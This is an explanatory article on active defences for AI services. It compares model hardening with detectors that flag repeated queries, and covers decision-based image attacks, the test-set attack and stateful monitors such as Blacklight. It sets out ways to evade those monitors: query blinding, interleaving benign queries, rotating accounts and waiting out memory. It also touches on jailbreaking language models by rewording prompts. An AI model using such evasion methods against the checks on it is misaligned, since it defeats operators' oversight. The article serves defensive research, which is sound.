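# Active defences for AI systems and why model hardening needs them

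## Model hardening, attacks by repeated queries, and what makes a defence active

In AI security, an active defence changes what a system returns, or whom it serves, when it detects a possible attack. It is usually contrasted with model hardening, which makes the model itself harder to fool before deployment. A hardened model handles an attacker's thousandth query exactly as it handled the first, whereas a system with an active defence may refuse the thousandth query, close the account behind it, return a wrong answer or pass the query to a weaker model. Researchers have measured such attacks and defences best on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, because success and failure are easy to count there. Companies that run large language models now face a similar problem with text.

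### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy give the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, which made a well-known classifier label it a gibbon. *Convolutional neural networks*, a review article for radiologists, reprints the picture with the classifier's confidence scores, which were 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it. Each pixel changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures.

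Goodfellow and colleagues computed the noise-like pattern by finding, for every pixel, which direction of change would raise the classifier's error, and then moving every pixel a tiny amount in that direction. They explain the effect using a simple linear model, which multiplies each of its n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m and every input shifts by ε in the worst direction, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. A photograph has many thousands of colour values, so shifts too small to see add up to a large change in the total. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. The effect can also persist when an image is printed and photographed. OpenAI describes an altered image, printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a smartphone, that led a classifier to label a washer as a safe.

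The counterpart for language models is the jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that gets a model to give help it is meant to refuse. Suppose a school sets up a homework tutor with instructions to give hints but never final answers. A pupil asks for the answer to a sum, gets a hint, and keeps rewording the request until, on the fifteenth rewording, the tutor gives the answer. Someone seeking dangerous help is in the same position, because they cannot see inside the model but can keep asking and need to succeed only once. The evidence also differs from that for images, because the size of a change to a picture can be measured, but there is no agreed measure of how far a reworded prompt is from the original or how complete the resulting help is.

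### Adversarial training

The main method of hardening is adversarial training, which Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, call the most reliable mitigation to date. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated it as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

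Here x is a training image, y its correct label, θ the model's adjustable parameters and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. Commonly, the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

In practice, the trainer applies the formula in a loop. For each training image, the trainer searches S for the change that raises the loss most, usually by altering the image in a few small steps that increase the loss and pulling it back whenever it leaves the permitted set. The trainer then adjusts θ so that the model labels the altered image correctly. The old alterations now work less well, so the trainer searches for new ones and repeats the process. The search can miss worse changes, so failing to find them doesn't rule them out. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search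 from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found no outliers, though they conceded that isolated worse cases could still exist.

The method has improved a good deal. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used an early form of it to cut a digit-reading model's error on inputs altered by one quick attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten categories, and their best model kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 hardened CIFAR-10 models from a public leaderboard, published from 2018 to 2024. The most robust of them labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.28% under a standard battery of four attacks. Those attacks still defeat it on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right.

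Hardening also reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs. The best unhardened model in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, about six points above the most robust model. Bunzel matched 96 of the 98 hardened models with unhardened ones of the same or a closely related design, and the hardened models are on average 7.6 points less accurate.

Operators normally freeze a model after training and validation. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe this as best practice, because any retraining could introduce faults that nobody has checked for. The frozen model gives the same image the same label, no matter who submits it or how often.

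### Attacks that need only the model's answers

Adversarial training runs its search with full access to the model. Most real attackers are black-box attackers, who can send queries and see responses but cannot see inside the model. If the service returns only its final answer, without scores or probabilities, they need a decision-based attack.

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced one that worked on realistic photographs, the Boundary Attack. In their example the attacker wants a picture that looks like a particular tiger cat but gets the label "Dalmatian". The attack begins at what seems the wrong end, with a photograph of a real Dalmatian. The label is already the wanted one, and the only trouble is that the picture looks nothing like the cat. The attacker then repeats a short routine:

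1. Nudge the current picture in a random direction that keeps it equally far from the cat picture, submit it, and see whether the label is still "Dalmatian".
2. If it is, take a small step towards the cat picture and submit again.
3. Keep the new picture if the label holds. Otherwise discard it and try another nudge.

The attack adjusts its step lengths as it runs. Up close, the boundary between two labels is almost flat, so roughly half of the sideways nudges should keep the label; if far fewer do, the nudges are too long. After about 10,000 queries, a person looking at the picture sees a cat and no trace of a dog, but the model still returns "Dalmatian". Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack on two commercial image-recognition services, using only the name each service ranked first. The services were harder to fool than the laboratory models, but most of the altered pictures were still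 close to indistinguishable from the originals.

The Boundary Attack wastes queries, because it learns little from a nudge that fails. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, put the failures to use. Each round of their attack opens with a binary search: the attacker blends the current picture with the original, asks for a label, and keeps halving the interval until the blend sits just on the wanted side of the boundary. Next come the probes. The attacker submits B slightly altered copies of that blend, each shifted a distance δ in a random direction u, and scores each answer φ as +1 if the wanted label holds and −1 if it does not. The average

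(1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu) u

points approximately straight away from the boundary, into the region where the wanted label holds. The attacker steps that way, searches back towards the original, and lands on the boundary at a closer point than before. B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the round number.

So an attacker who sees only labels, each giving a single yes or no, can combine many of them to estimate something close to the gradient that a fully informed attacker would compute directly. With 1,000 queries and any wrong label counting as success, the attack kept every pixel within the 8-in-255 limit for around 70% of its adversarial examples. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to match that. The models had not been hardened, and forcing one particular wrong label took more queries. Both attacks are old for this field, but *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*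 (2026) still presents them as its examples of decision-based attacks.

Successive queries in such an attack resemble one another, largely because the method requires it. The binary search submits blends of the same two pictures, and the probes are even more alike. Chen and colleagues set δ to the remaining distance from the original divided by the number of colour values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so each of the hundred probes differs from the central picture by about one three-thousandth of the remaining distance. Honest customers seldom upload a hundred near-copies of one photograph, and Chen and colleagues noted that a service might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud. Stateful detection, the practice of judging a query in the light of earlier ones, relies on this similarity, although attackers can try to disguise it.

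### What makes a defence active

A frozen model cannot respond to any of this. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, whose experiments set learning attackers against learning defenders, describe active defences as "those that dynamically control system responses". In the narrower sense that fits AI services, an active defence has two parts. A detector puts a flag on a query, a conversation or an account that it suspects, and the system then gives the flagged party something other than normal service. Four responses are available:

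- The system can refuse, returning no answer or an open statement that it will not help.
- It can limit or ban, slowing the flagged account down or cutting it off.
- It can mislead, returning a deliberately wrong or useless answer that looks like a normal one. The usual name for this is misdirection.
- It can answer with a less capable model, an arrangement known as fallback.

All four responses also affect honest users when the detector produces a false positive, meaning it flags an honest query or user as an attack. The harm depends on the response. Misleading a customer can be worse than refusing one, because a refused customer knows to try again while a misled one may act on the wrong answer.

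A safety classifier is a separate model that screens the requests sent to a main model, or the main model's answers, for content that the operator forbids. It is not an active defence by itself, because it judges every request by the same rule. A given request gets the same verdict whoever sends it and however many attempts came before, so an attacker faces one larger frozen system with an extra boundary to find. The classifier becomes the detector of an active defence when its flag sets off one of the four responses, such as when the system sends the flagged request to a weaker model or counts the flag towards a ban. The distinction is less clear in deployed systems, since blocking a single request is already a refusal. The difference that matters against a persistent attacker is whether the system treats the fifteenth attempt the same as the first.

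Adding random noise to everyone's answers is not an active defence either, because the noise is added whether or not a user is suspected. Random variation in answers near the boundary makes the boundary harder for an attacker to locate, but honest users get the same noise, and an attacker can repeat a query and take the majority answer. Brendel and colleagues expected decision-based attacks to withstand randomness better than attacks that rely on scores, and *PopSkipJump* (2021) later adapted Chen and colleagues' method to classifiers whose answers are random.

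"Active defence" has an older and wider use in computer security, where it can mislead. The US Department of Defense defines it as limited offensive action and counterattack, so some people take it to mean "hacking back", or breaking into the attacker's machines. All four responses change only the defender's own service. Xu (2020), in *Cybersecurity Dynamics*, also excludes hacking back, but reserves "active" for programs that patrol a defender's network and clean up compromised computers. Xu calls a defence "adaptive" when it is adjusted to disrupt an attack already detected, and this category is the closest to what AI researchers call active defence.

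The most familiar active defence in the wider sense is the honeypot, a decoy that looks like a valuable part of a system but is isolated and watched. Some operators have run mail servers that appear to forward messages from anyone. When a spammer sends a test message, the operator lets it through, but delivers none of the spam that follows. Honeypots are similar to misdirection, but few honest users have any reason to contact a decoy server, so its operator can deceive every visitor. An AI company has to deliver its misleading answers through the same interface its customers use, so it has to decide each time whether it is dealing with a customer or an attacker.

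### Two borderline cases

A password form that locks after ten failures is an active defence, even though its rule is fixed and involves no learning. Ten failures in a row are grounds for suspicion, so the form then rejects even the correct password, which would have opened the account on the first attempt. An owner who forgets the password and gets locked out is a false positive. Two similar measures are not active defences. A minimum password length is hardening, because it makes each guess less likely to succeed and never changes. A two-second delay on every login resembles noise added for everyone, because it applies no matter who is logging in.

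A filter that its operator retrains every month is not an active defence. It does not change between retrainings, and the new version arrives on schedule whether or not anyone is attacking. Xu would call it proactive, meaning that it changes without anyone needing to detect an attack. Training the new version on last month's attacks hardens it further but does not help much with timing. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, and at that rate the 10,000 queries of the Dalmatian attack take less than six minutes. An operator who noticed an attack in progress and replaced the filter within that time would be running an active defence.

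## Why a hardened model that always answers truthfully can still be beaten

The case for adding active defences to a hardened model is that the model still makes some mistakes, and an attacker can search for them by querying it repeatedly. A truthful answer here means the label the model ranks highest, which may be wrong. Each truthful answer helps the attacker find a mistake, which the attacker can then use again. A fixed model that always answers truthfully will therefore fail in time.

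### Objections to each step

There is strong evidence that hardened models still make mistakes. Of the ten hardened CIFAR-10 models in *Auto-ART* (2026), even the best gets nearly three in ten attacked images wrong, and the weakest gets more than half wrong. For language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, bypassed 12 published defences using attacks adapted to each one. Their success rates were mostly above 90%, although most of those defences were originally reported to have rates near zero. Mistakes remain possible even in classifiers that come with a mathematical proof that no sufficiently small change can alter their answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such classifiers, point out that the proof covers stability, not correctness. If the model mistakes a picture of a cat for a dog, the proof guarantees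 only that it will make the same mistake with every nearly identical picture.

Whether an attacker can keep querying depends on the setting. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019), a position paper without experiments, compares a guarded building with a detector of faked images. At the building, a guard photographs each visitor and a face-recognition system checks the photograph against a list of people allowed in. An intruder who hopes to fool the system with patterned glasses has to turn up in person and risks arrest with every failed attempt. Someone spreading political fakes, by contrast, can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts, see which ones the detector passes, and circulate one of those. Having passed the detector, that fake is more credible than it would be if no detector existed. An operator can make a service more like the guarded building by limiting how many queries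 each user may send.

Truthful answers help an attacker most near the boundary between two labels. Chen and colleagues' attack uses yes-or-no labels to estimate which direction to move in. They proved that, for a picture exactly on the boundary, this estimate becomes correct on average as the probes shrink, provided the model's scores vary smoothly there. They accept that such attacks may work poorly if a system restricts queries near the boundary or labels uncertain inputs "unknown". If the search starts from an arbitrary picture of the wanted category, it may also get stuck on an altered picture that no small adjustment improves, even though another is much closer to the original.

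An attacker can easily reuse a frozen model's mistakes. This matters a great deal to a spammer who has found one message that passes the filter. It matters less to the intruder at the building, who needs a mistake that works with their own face, and not at all to an attacker who needs to succeed only once. An operator who keeps a record of queries can also easily recognise identical ones.

### The test-set attack

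Goodfellow uses a simple attack, with no altered images, to show how much damage repetition can do. Researchers usually measure robustness by drawing test images at random, letting an attacker make a small change to each, and averaging the results. Real attackers can often choose the image as well as the change. In the test-set attack, which Goodfellow credits to Justin Gilmer and colleagues, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong, then submits that image for every remaining query.

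Suppose the classifier mislabels a share r of ordinary images. The attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find a mistake. With m queries in all, the error rate under attack is about

(m − 1/r) / m

Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of ordinary images (r = 0.02) and an attacker makes as many queries as there are images in the CIFAR-10 test set (m = 10,000). The attacker finds a mistake after about 50 tries and repeats it for the other 9,950 queries, so the classifier is wrong on 99.5% of the attacker's queries. The attacker needs no mathematics or knowledge of the model, only the ability to recognise a wrong label. For any r above zero, the error rate on the attacker's queries approaches 100% as m grows.

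Gilmer and colleagues suggested lowering the ordinary error rate, but Goodfellow replies that this only delays the failure. He calculates that keeping the error rate under attack at 5% over 10,000 queries would require an ordinary error rate of roughly 0.0001, or one mistake in 10,000 images. He thinks it reasonable to believe that even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes than that on many tasks.

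Goodfellow's calculation underestimates the error rate an attacker can cause. It assumes every search takes the average number of tries, which makes little difference when 1/r is much smaller than m. But at r = 0.0001, the average search is as long as the whole attack. The chance of at least one mistake in 10,000 independent tries is about 63%, and an attacker who finds one early can repeat it thousands of times. Averaged over all attackers, the error rate is about 37%. Reducing it to 5% would require an r of about 0.00001, a tenth of his figure.

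The attack is weaker when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Goodfellow's rough estimate divides r by the number of possible labels. With the ten labels of CIFAR-10, the search grows from 50 tries to 500, which still leaves 9,500 queries for repeating the mistake. In speech recognition the output is a whole sentence, so an attacker will almost certainly never get one chosen sentence by chance. A jailbreak is easier than the speech example suggests, because any wording that gives the forbidden help will do.

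### Why adversarial training and fixed randomness do not stop it

Adversarial training improves a model's answers on altered images, but the test-set attack uses unaltered ones. Goodfellow notes that hardening often makes the model worse on those. At the accuracies in Bunzel's comparison, the best unhardened model would average 200 tries before its first mistake, and the most robust hardened model about 16. Classifiers with proofs of stability have the same problem, since their mistakes are just as repeatable.

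Goodfellow argues that a classifier that answers partly at random can also be beaten, because its probabilities stay fixed. A mistake may not happen again when the attacker repeats the query, but the attacker can submit each image several times, record how often its label is wrong, and concentrate on the image with the worst record. Randomness slows the attack, because the attacker has to decide when to stop looking for a worse image. But if some image is more likely to get a particular wrong label than the correct one, the correct label has less than half of the total probability, so the attacker can eventually push the error rate above 50% by repeating that image.

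Randomness has also done poorly against attacks that alter images. Chen and colleagues tested their attack against region-based classification, which labels many random points around the submitted image and returns the majority label, and found that it slowed the attack only slightly. The test images were handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, with pixel values from 0 to 1. After 2,000 queries, the attack had succeeded on 82% of images when it could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and on 93% when the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes could be up to 3.

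Goodfellow concludes that the model has to become a moving target. His simplest example is a classifier that remembers every input and refuses to label any it has seen before. An attacker can then exploit each mistake only once, so the error rate under attack is no higher than r. But an attacker can easily evade this defence by changing a pixel or two, and a spam filter that used it would fail honest users whenever two of them received the same email. Goodfellow offers it only to show that a system whose answers depend on earlier queries can do something that no fixed model can.

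His larger proposal is a model that keeps changing its decision rule while in use, but he doubted this would be enough by itself and suggested combining it with measures such as limiting access.

### Is it necessary to depart from truthful answers?

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues make a stronger claim about HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), the label-only attack by Chen and colleagues. Let F(x) be the scores that an adversarially trained model gives to the possible labels of an image x, and let D be the rule that turns those scores into an answer. A truthful system uses the rule arg max, which picks the label with the highest score. Let ε be the largest change that still counts as imperceptible. According to their Proposition III.1, HSJA's final pictures can stay at least ε away from the originals, on average, only if two conditions hold:

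- D is not arg max, so the system sometimes returns something other than its top label.
- Some context τ, such as the history of earlier queries, changes the answer to at least one query. In symbols, D(F(x)) ≠ D′(τ, F(x)), where D′ is a version of D that takes the context into account.

The proof of the first condition starts from the fact that HSJA's binary search, probes and steps away from the boundary all rely only on whether the model returned the wanted label. If that information is always truthful, HSJA converges, and the proof assumes that the picture it converges on is closer than ε. Operators freeze their models, which rules out retraining, so only the rule D can change.

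The second condition follows from the need to serve honest users. Suppose a customer submits the same picture that an attacker is using as a probe. A system without memory has to treat the two alike, so it can refuse or mislead the attacker only by doing the same to the customer. To treat them differently, it needs a record of earlier queries.

A classifier can resist HSJA while still using arg max, so departing from the top label is not strictly necessary. Suppose a classifier gives the same label to every picture within ε of the original. An attacker can send any number of queries and get a truthful answer to each, but every picture with a different label lies farther away than ε.

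Such classifiers exist. Brau and colleagues describe networks built so that their scores cannot change faster than a known rate L, called a Lipschitz constant. When the input moves by some distance, the scores move by at most L times that distance. If the top score leads the next one by a margin M, no change of straight-line distance up to

M / (L × √2)

can alter the label. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.6, the guaranteed radius is about 0.42. The operator gets this guarantee by running the model once on the image, with no search for attacks.

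The assumption that excludes these classifiers is in the appendix to the paper by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues. Their proof uses a theorem by Chen and colleagues that HSJA converges to a stationary point, and then assumes that reaching a stationary point means coming within ε of the original. A stationary point is a picture on the boundary where the straight line back to the original meets the boundary at a right angle, so tiny sideways moves bring almost no improvement. The theorem does not limit its distance from the original, which can be very small or very large. The theorem also covers only classifiers with two labels and smooth scores, and only a version of the attack that can read the gradient directly instead of estimating it from answers.

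If the model mislabels some picture within ε of the original, and the attacker's search does not get stuck before reaching it, the attacker will eventually find that picture by using the model's truthful answers.

How much the exception matters depends on how large a radius a network can guarantee. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares several networks of this type on CIFAR-10. An earlier design, AOL Large, labels 71.6% of unaltered images correctly. For 49.0% of images, its label is correct and provably stays the same under any change up to a distance of 0.42. *LipNeXt* improves on earlier designs and extends the method to networks with one to two billion parameters. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, however, allow a successful attack to change the image by a distance of up to 3, about seven times the radius that AOL Large guarantees for about half the images.

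A larger proven radius would not stop the test-set attack. AOL Large mislabels 28.4% of ordinary images, so an attacker would find a mistake to repeat after three or four tries on average. If the radius is large enough, a proof of stability can replace an active defence against an attacker who needs a small, hidden change to a particular picture, but not against one who is content to find any mistake and repeat it.

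### What hardening achieved without an active defence

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues measured how much hardening helps when it is the only defence. They trained two copies of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with adversarial training, and attacked each copy with the same 100 pairs of pictures. Each attack started from a picture with the label the attacker wanted and altered it to bring it closer to the other picture in the pair while keeping that label. The pictures in each pair were 20.01 apart on average. An attack succeeded if it got within a distance of 3 in 5,000 queries.

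They used two attacks, HSJA and BAGS. BAGS refines the Boundary Attack by choosing its random nudges more carefully. They ran each attack first with its standard settings and then in a self-adaptive version that learned from the model's responses how to adjust its settings.

| Attack | Model | Mean distance after 1,000 queries | After 2,000 | After 5,000 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
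| HSJA, standard | Unhardened | 3.42 | 1.43 | 0.41 | 100% |
| HSJA, standard | Hardened | 3.73 | 1.74 | 0.75 | 100% |
| HSJA, self-adaptive | Unhardened | 3.14 | 1.31 | 0.39 | 100% |
| HSJA, self-adaptive | Hardened | 3.64 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 100% |
| BAGS, standard | Unhardened | 8.27 | 7.86 | 7.26 | 5% |
| BAGS, standard | Hardened | 8.72 | 8.42 | 7.94 | 4% |
| BAGS, self-adaptive | Unhardened | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 100% |
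| BAGS, self-adaptive | Hardened | 1.74 | 1.13 | 0.79 | 100% |

HSJA succeeded on every pair despite the hardening, but it needed more queries, which Tsingenopoulos and colleagues call a tax on the attacker. After 5,000 queries, the attacker had reduced the mean change to 0.75 on the hardened model and 0.41 on the unhardened one. On the unhardened model, the attacker had passed 0.75 somewhere between 2,000 and 5,000 queries.

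Honest users are also worse off, because accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.69% to 87.76%. That means almost 50% more mistakes, which would shorten the average search in a test-set attack from 12 tries to 8.

The BAGS results show how easily a weak attack can make a model look safer than it is. With standard settings, BAGS nearly always failed, even on the unhardened model, but the self-adaptive version succeeded every time on both the hardened and unhardened models. An operator who tested only the standard settings might have judged both models safe.

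The 100% success rates are partly due to a generous definition of success. A change of distance 3, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, moves each value by about 14 steps on the 255-step scale. The leaderboard Bunzel uses limits this kind of distance to 0.5, or about 2 steps per value. HSJA's mean of 0.75 on the hardened model is above that limit, so at least some of those attacks would have counted as failures after 5,000 queries, and hardening would have looked more useful. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues found that the distance kept falling with more queries, which suggests that a stricter limit would delay many of the successes. They did not test the attacks on the strongest hardened models in Bunzel's list, so how much those models would hinder the attacks is unknown.

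Hardening worked much better on MNIST. Under the same limits, it reduced standard HSJA's success rate from 73% of pairs to 30%. HSJA's mean distance against the hardened model was 3.41 after 5,000 queries. Hardening lowered ordinary accuracy by only about a fifth of a percentage point. The self-adaptive version of BAGS did best against the hardened model, succeeding on 51% of pairs.

Chen and colleagues had earlier found a hardened MNIST model even harder to beat. When HSJA could change each pixel by up to 0.3, it succeeded on 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries. An established attack with full access to the model succeeded on only 7.4%, so HSJA's low success rate was not simply due to the model's workings being hidden.

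These digit models answered every query truthfully and still protected many of their images. The proposition allows for this only if the attacks needed more queries. Handwritten digits are an easy task, though, and nobody has shown the same resistance on CIFAR-10. For tasks like CIFAR-10, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues have good evidence that hardening alone is insufficient against an attacker with a few thousand queries, but their proof does not establish that hardening alone must be insufficient.

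### Attackers who can prepare elsewhere

An active defence can respond only to queries it receives, so it does not protect against an attacker who has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. Anyone who has downloaded an open model has its weights. The attacker can then search for mistakes on a private machine, where the defender cannot detect suspicious queries or withhold answers.

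A copy of the system serves the same purpose. The intruder in Goodfellow's example could buy the face-recognition product that the building uses, try out glasses at home, and go to the door only once a pair works. Remembering past inputs would not help the operator either. An attacker who has found 10,000 different inputs that fool a copy can submit each one once and reach an error rate of 100% without repeating a query. Goodfellow hoped that a future model might change unpredictably enough for an attacker's copy to go out of date, but he did not have a design for one.

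An attacker without a copy of the target may be able to use a similar model instead, because altered pictures that fool one model often fool another. Chen and colleagues describe two methods, which are to prepare the pictures on a group of other models or to train a substitute on the target's own answers. However, the attacker often needs a carefully designed substitute, or even some of the original training data, and the operator can harden the target in advance with adversarial examples made on several other models. Training a substitute on the target's answers also takes queries, which an active defence can look for. It has far less to look for when the pictures are prepared entirely on other models, because the attacker may need only one query to use each picture.

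Hardening still helps in all these cases, because it makes the altered input less likely to work wherever the attacker prepared it. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues make the same distinction, so they treat active defences as an addition to adversarial training. Active defences help most when the attacker cannot obtain the model or a close substitute and has to learn from the live service.

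## How a system comes to suspect an attack

Refusing, banning, misleading and answering with a weaker model all depend on how well the detector separates attackers from honest users.

### Four units of suspicion

Detectors differ in how much they look at before reaching a verdict:

- A single query. The detector examines one request and then forgets it. Researchers have had little success in telling an altered picture from an ordinary one this way.
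- A conversation. The detector reads each request together with what came before it in the same exchange. It could notice the pupil who rewords one question fifteen times, unless the pupil opens a new chat for each attempt.
- An account. The detector keeps a record of what a user has sent across all conversations. An attacker can get round it by opening more accounts.
- Traffic across accounts. The detector compares queries from all users, a form of batch-level monitoring. Companies also use such monitoring to look for distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers without permission.

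Examining traffic in wider units makes it harder for an attacker to hide. It also means comparing more legitimate traffic, so chance resemblances become more common, and the operator has to store more of what customers send.

### Measuring the distance to earlier queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built an account-level detector for image classifiers. (This is a different Chen from the one behind HopSkipJumpAttack.) It looks for the near-copies that attacks by repeated queries produce, and it handles each query in four steps:

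1. Encode. A small neural network turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. Store. The system saves the list in a memory that it keeps separately for each account.
3. Compare. It finds the 50 saved lists closest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
4. Flag. If the average falls below a threshold, the system flags the query. It can then ban the account and clear its memory.

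The encoder is there because pixel distances are easy to manipulate. Adding 0.05 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it a straight-line distance of 2.77, although a person sees the same picture slightly brighter. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore trained the encoder on two kinds of pairs. One pair holds a picture and a rotated, shifted or otherwise lightly edited copy, with encodings a and a′. The other holds two unrelated pictures, with encodings b and b′. Training minimises

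‖a − a′‖² + max(0, m² − ‖b − b′‖²)

The first term of the loss pulls the encodings of similar pictures together. The second pushes the encodings of unrelated pictures apart until they are at least m = √10 from each other. Storing encodings also takes less space than storing the pictures, and the operator doesn't have to keep customers' images.

Using more neighbours lets the operator set a higher threshold without flagging more honest queries, but it also delays detection, because the detector cannot flag anything until an account has sent that many queries. The gain levels off at about 50 neighbours. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures if someone submitted them all in random order.

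The measure of success was the number of flags an attacker sets off before producing one adversarial example, since the attacker loses an account with each flag. The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 flags. NES, an attack that estimates gradients by probing, needed 325,200 queries and set off 6,377. Both attacks set off about one flag every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for this detector, which needs 50 stored queries before it can flag another and clears them after each flag. Both attacks still succeeded every time, so the only protection is the cost of new accounts.

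Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tried to beat their own detector with query blinding, which alters each query before submission so that the stored queries look unlike one another but the classifier's label stays the same. The most successful version used a neural network trained to make these alterations. It produced an adversarial example in 76% of attempts and set off 97 flags for each. The same attack set off only 12 flags against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, so the encoder made the attacker use about eight times as many accounts.

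An attacker could instead stay on one account and wait for the operator's record of past queries to expire. If the operator keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that would set off 97 flags would take more than a year to complete undetected, even for an attacker who knows in advance which queries would be flagged.

### Blacklight's fingerprints

A detector that checks each account separately offers little protection against someone with hundreds of accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each picture with every picture that anyone has recently submitted, so it does not need to know who sent a query. The comparison must therefore be much faster.

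Blacklight rounds the picture's colour values to coarse steps of 50 on the 0-to-255 scale, which removes most tiny changes. It puts the rounded values in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time, which gives 3,053 overlapping windows for a CIFAR-10 picture. It puts each window through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same number but cannot practically be run backwards. Blacklight keeps the 50 highest hashes as the picture's fingerprint, and flags a query if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any one earlier query.

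A small change to a picture affects only some of the windows, so most of the fingerprint survives. An attacker cannot tell which windows matter, because the operator mixes a secret value into the hash. The operator can look up matching hashes in a table, so search time barely grows with the number of stored fingerprints. Comparing a query with 100,000 earlier fingerprints takes a few milliseconds.

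Li and colleagues tested Blacklight on handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB), CIFAR-10 and the larger photographs of the ImageNet collection. They ran five attacks, each with up to 100,000 queries. Blacklight flagged every attack before it succeeded, usually within 2 to 7 queries, though the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. False positives stayed below 0.1%. On CIFAR-10 they also ran the detector by Chen, Carlini and Wagner, and supposed that the attacker carried on from a new account after each flag:

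| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Attack queries flagged, Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Attack queries flagged, Blacklight | Attack success, Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Attack success, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using scores | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, using labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO, using scores | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
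| HopSkipJumpAttack | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The older detector flags a low share of queries largely because it clears its memory after each flag, which limits it to at most one query in 51, or just under 2%. That is enough if every flag is a setback for the attacker, but almost worthless if accounts are free. Blacklight keeps its memory after a flag, so an attacker who changes accounts is still checked against the same stored fingerprints.

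Blacklight's results depend on the attacker needing many queries and only a small change to the image. When Li and colleagues allowed changes four times as large on CIFAR-10, Blacklight caught only 40% of the Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks. Requiring 15 matching hashes instead of 25 raised detection of the Boundary Attack to 95%, but detection of HopSkipJumpAttack stayed at 40% and the false positive rate rose to 0.74%. They also simulated much more efficient attacks by keeping only a few queries from each recorded attack. With ten queries left, Blacklight caught 31% to 100%, depending on the type of attack. A later attack called OARS evaded Blacklight by using its refusals to adapt.

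### Monitoring with a short memory

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers have judged defences too harshly by letting attackers query a model without monitoring. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier 100 times in each setting and stopped each attack when the classifier gave a wrong label or a detector raised a flag. They compared Blacklight with two simpler detectors, one measuring pixel differences and the other using a different hash. All three stored only the last 50 queries.

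The detector Blacklight stopped 87 of 100 runs of Square, a black-box attack that uses the classifier's scores, when the classifier was hardened, and 76 when it was not. The difference was larger for projected gradient descent, the step-by-step search used in adversarial training, where Blacklight stopped 93 runs with hardening and 59 without. Projected gradient descent needs full access to the model, so the Square results are closer to a real threat. Combining the two kinds of defence helped against both attacks because hardening forces the attacker to make more queries, and each extra query gives Blacklight another chance to detect the attack.

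The short memory was easy to exploit. When the attacker sent 35 rounds of ordinary pictures between attack rounds, Blacklight's count fell from 93 to 75 for projected gradient descent and from 87 to 67 for Square. Eykholt and colleagues report that the attacks almost always succeeded with longer gaps. The attacker has to send the extra queries and guess how long the memory is.

Blacklight's designers assumed a much longer memory, which the operator clears about once a day. An attacker could stop after each refusal and resume after the next clearing, but Li and colleagues found that even the fastest attack on CIFAR-10 would then take 1,092 days.

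### Why catching more attacks means flagging more honest users

Every detector of this kind needs a threshold. A looser threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more legitimate ones. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues train their detector to choose the threshold. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) looked for a mathematical limit on how good this trade-off can be in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*.

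In their simplest model, an input consists of d values. The detector rounds each value to the nearest whole number, and flags a query if all its rounded values equal those of an earlier one. The attacker takes an honest input and adds random noise with standard deviation β to every value. Then

α_det ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))^d × (1 − α_fp)

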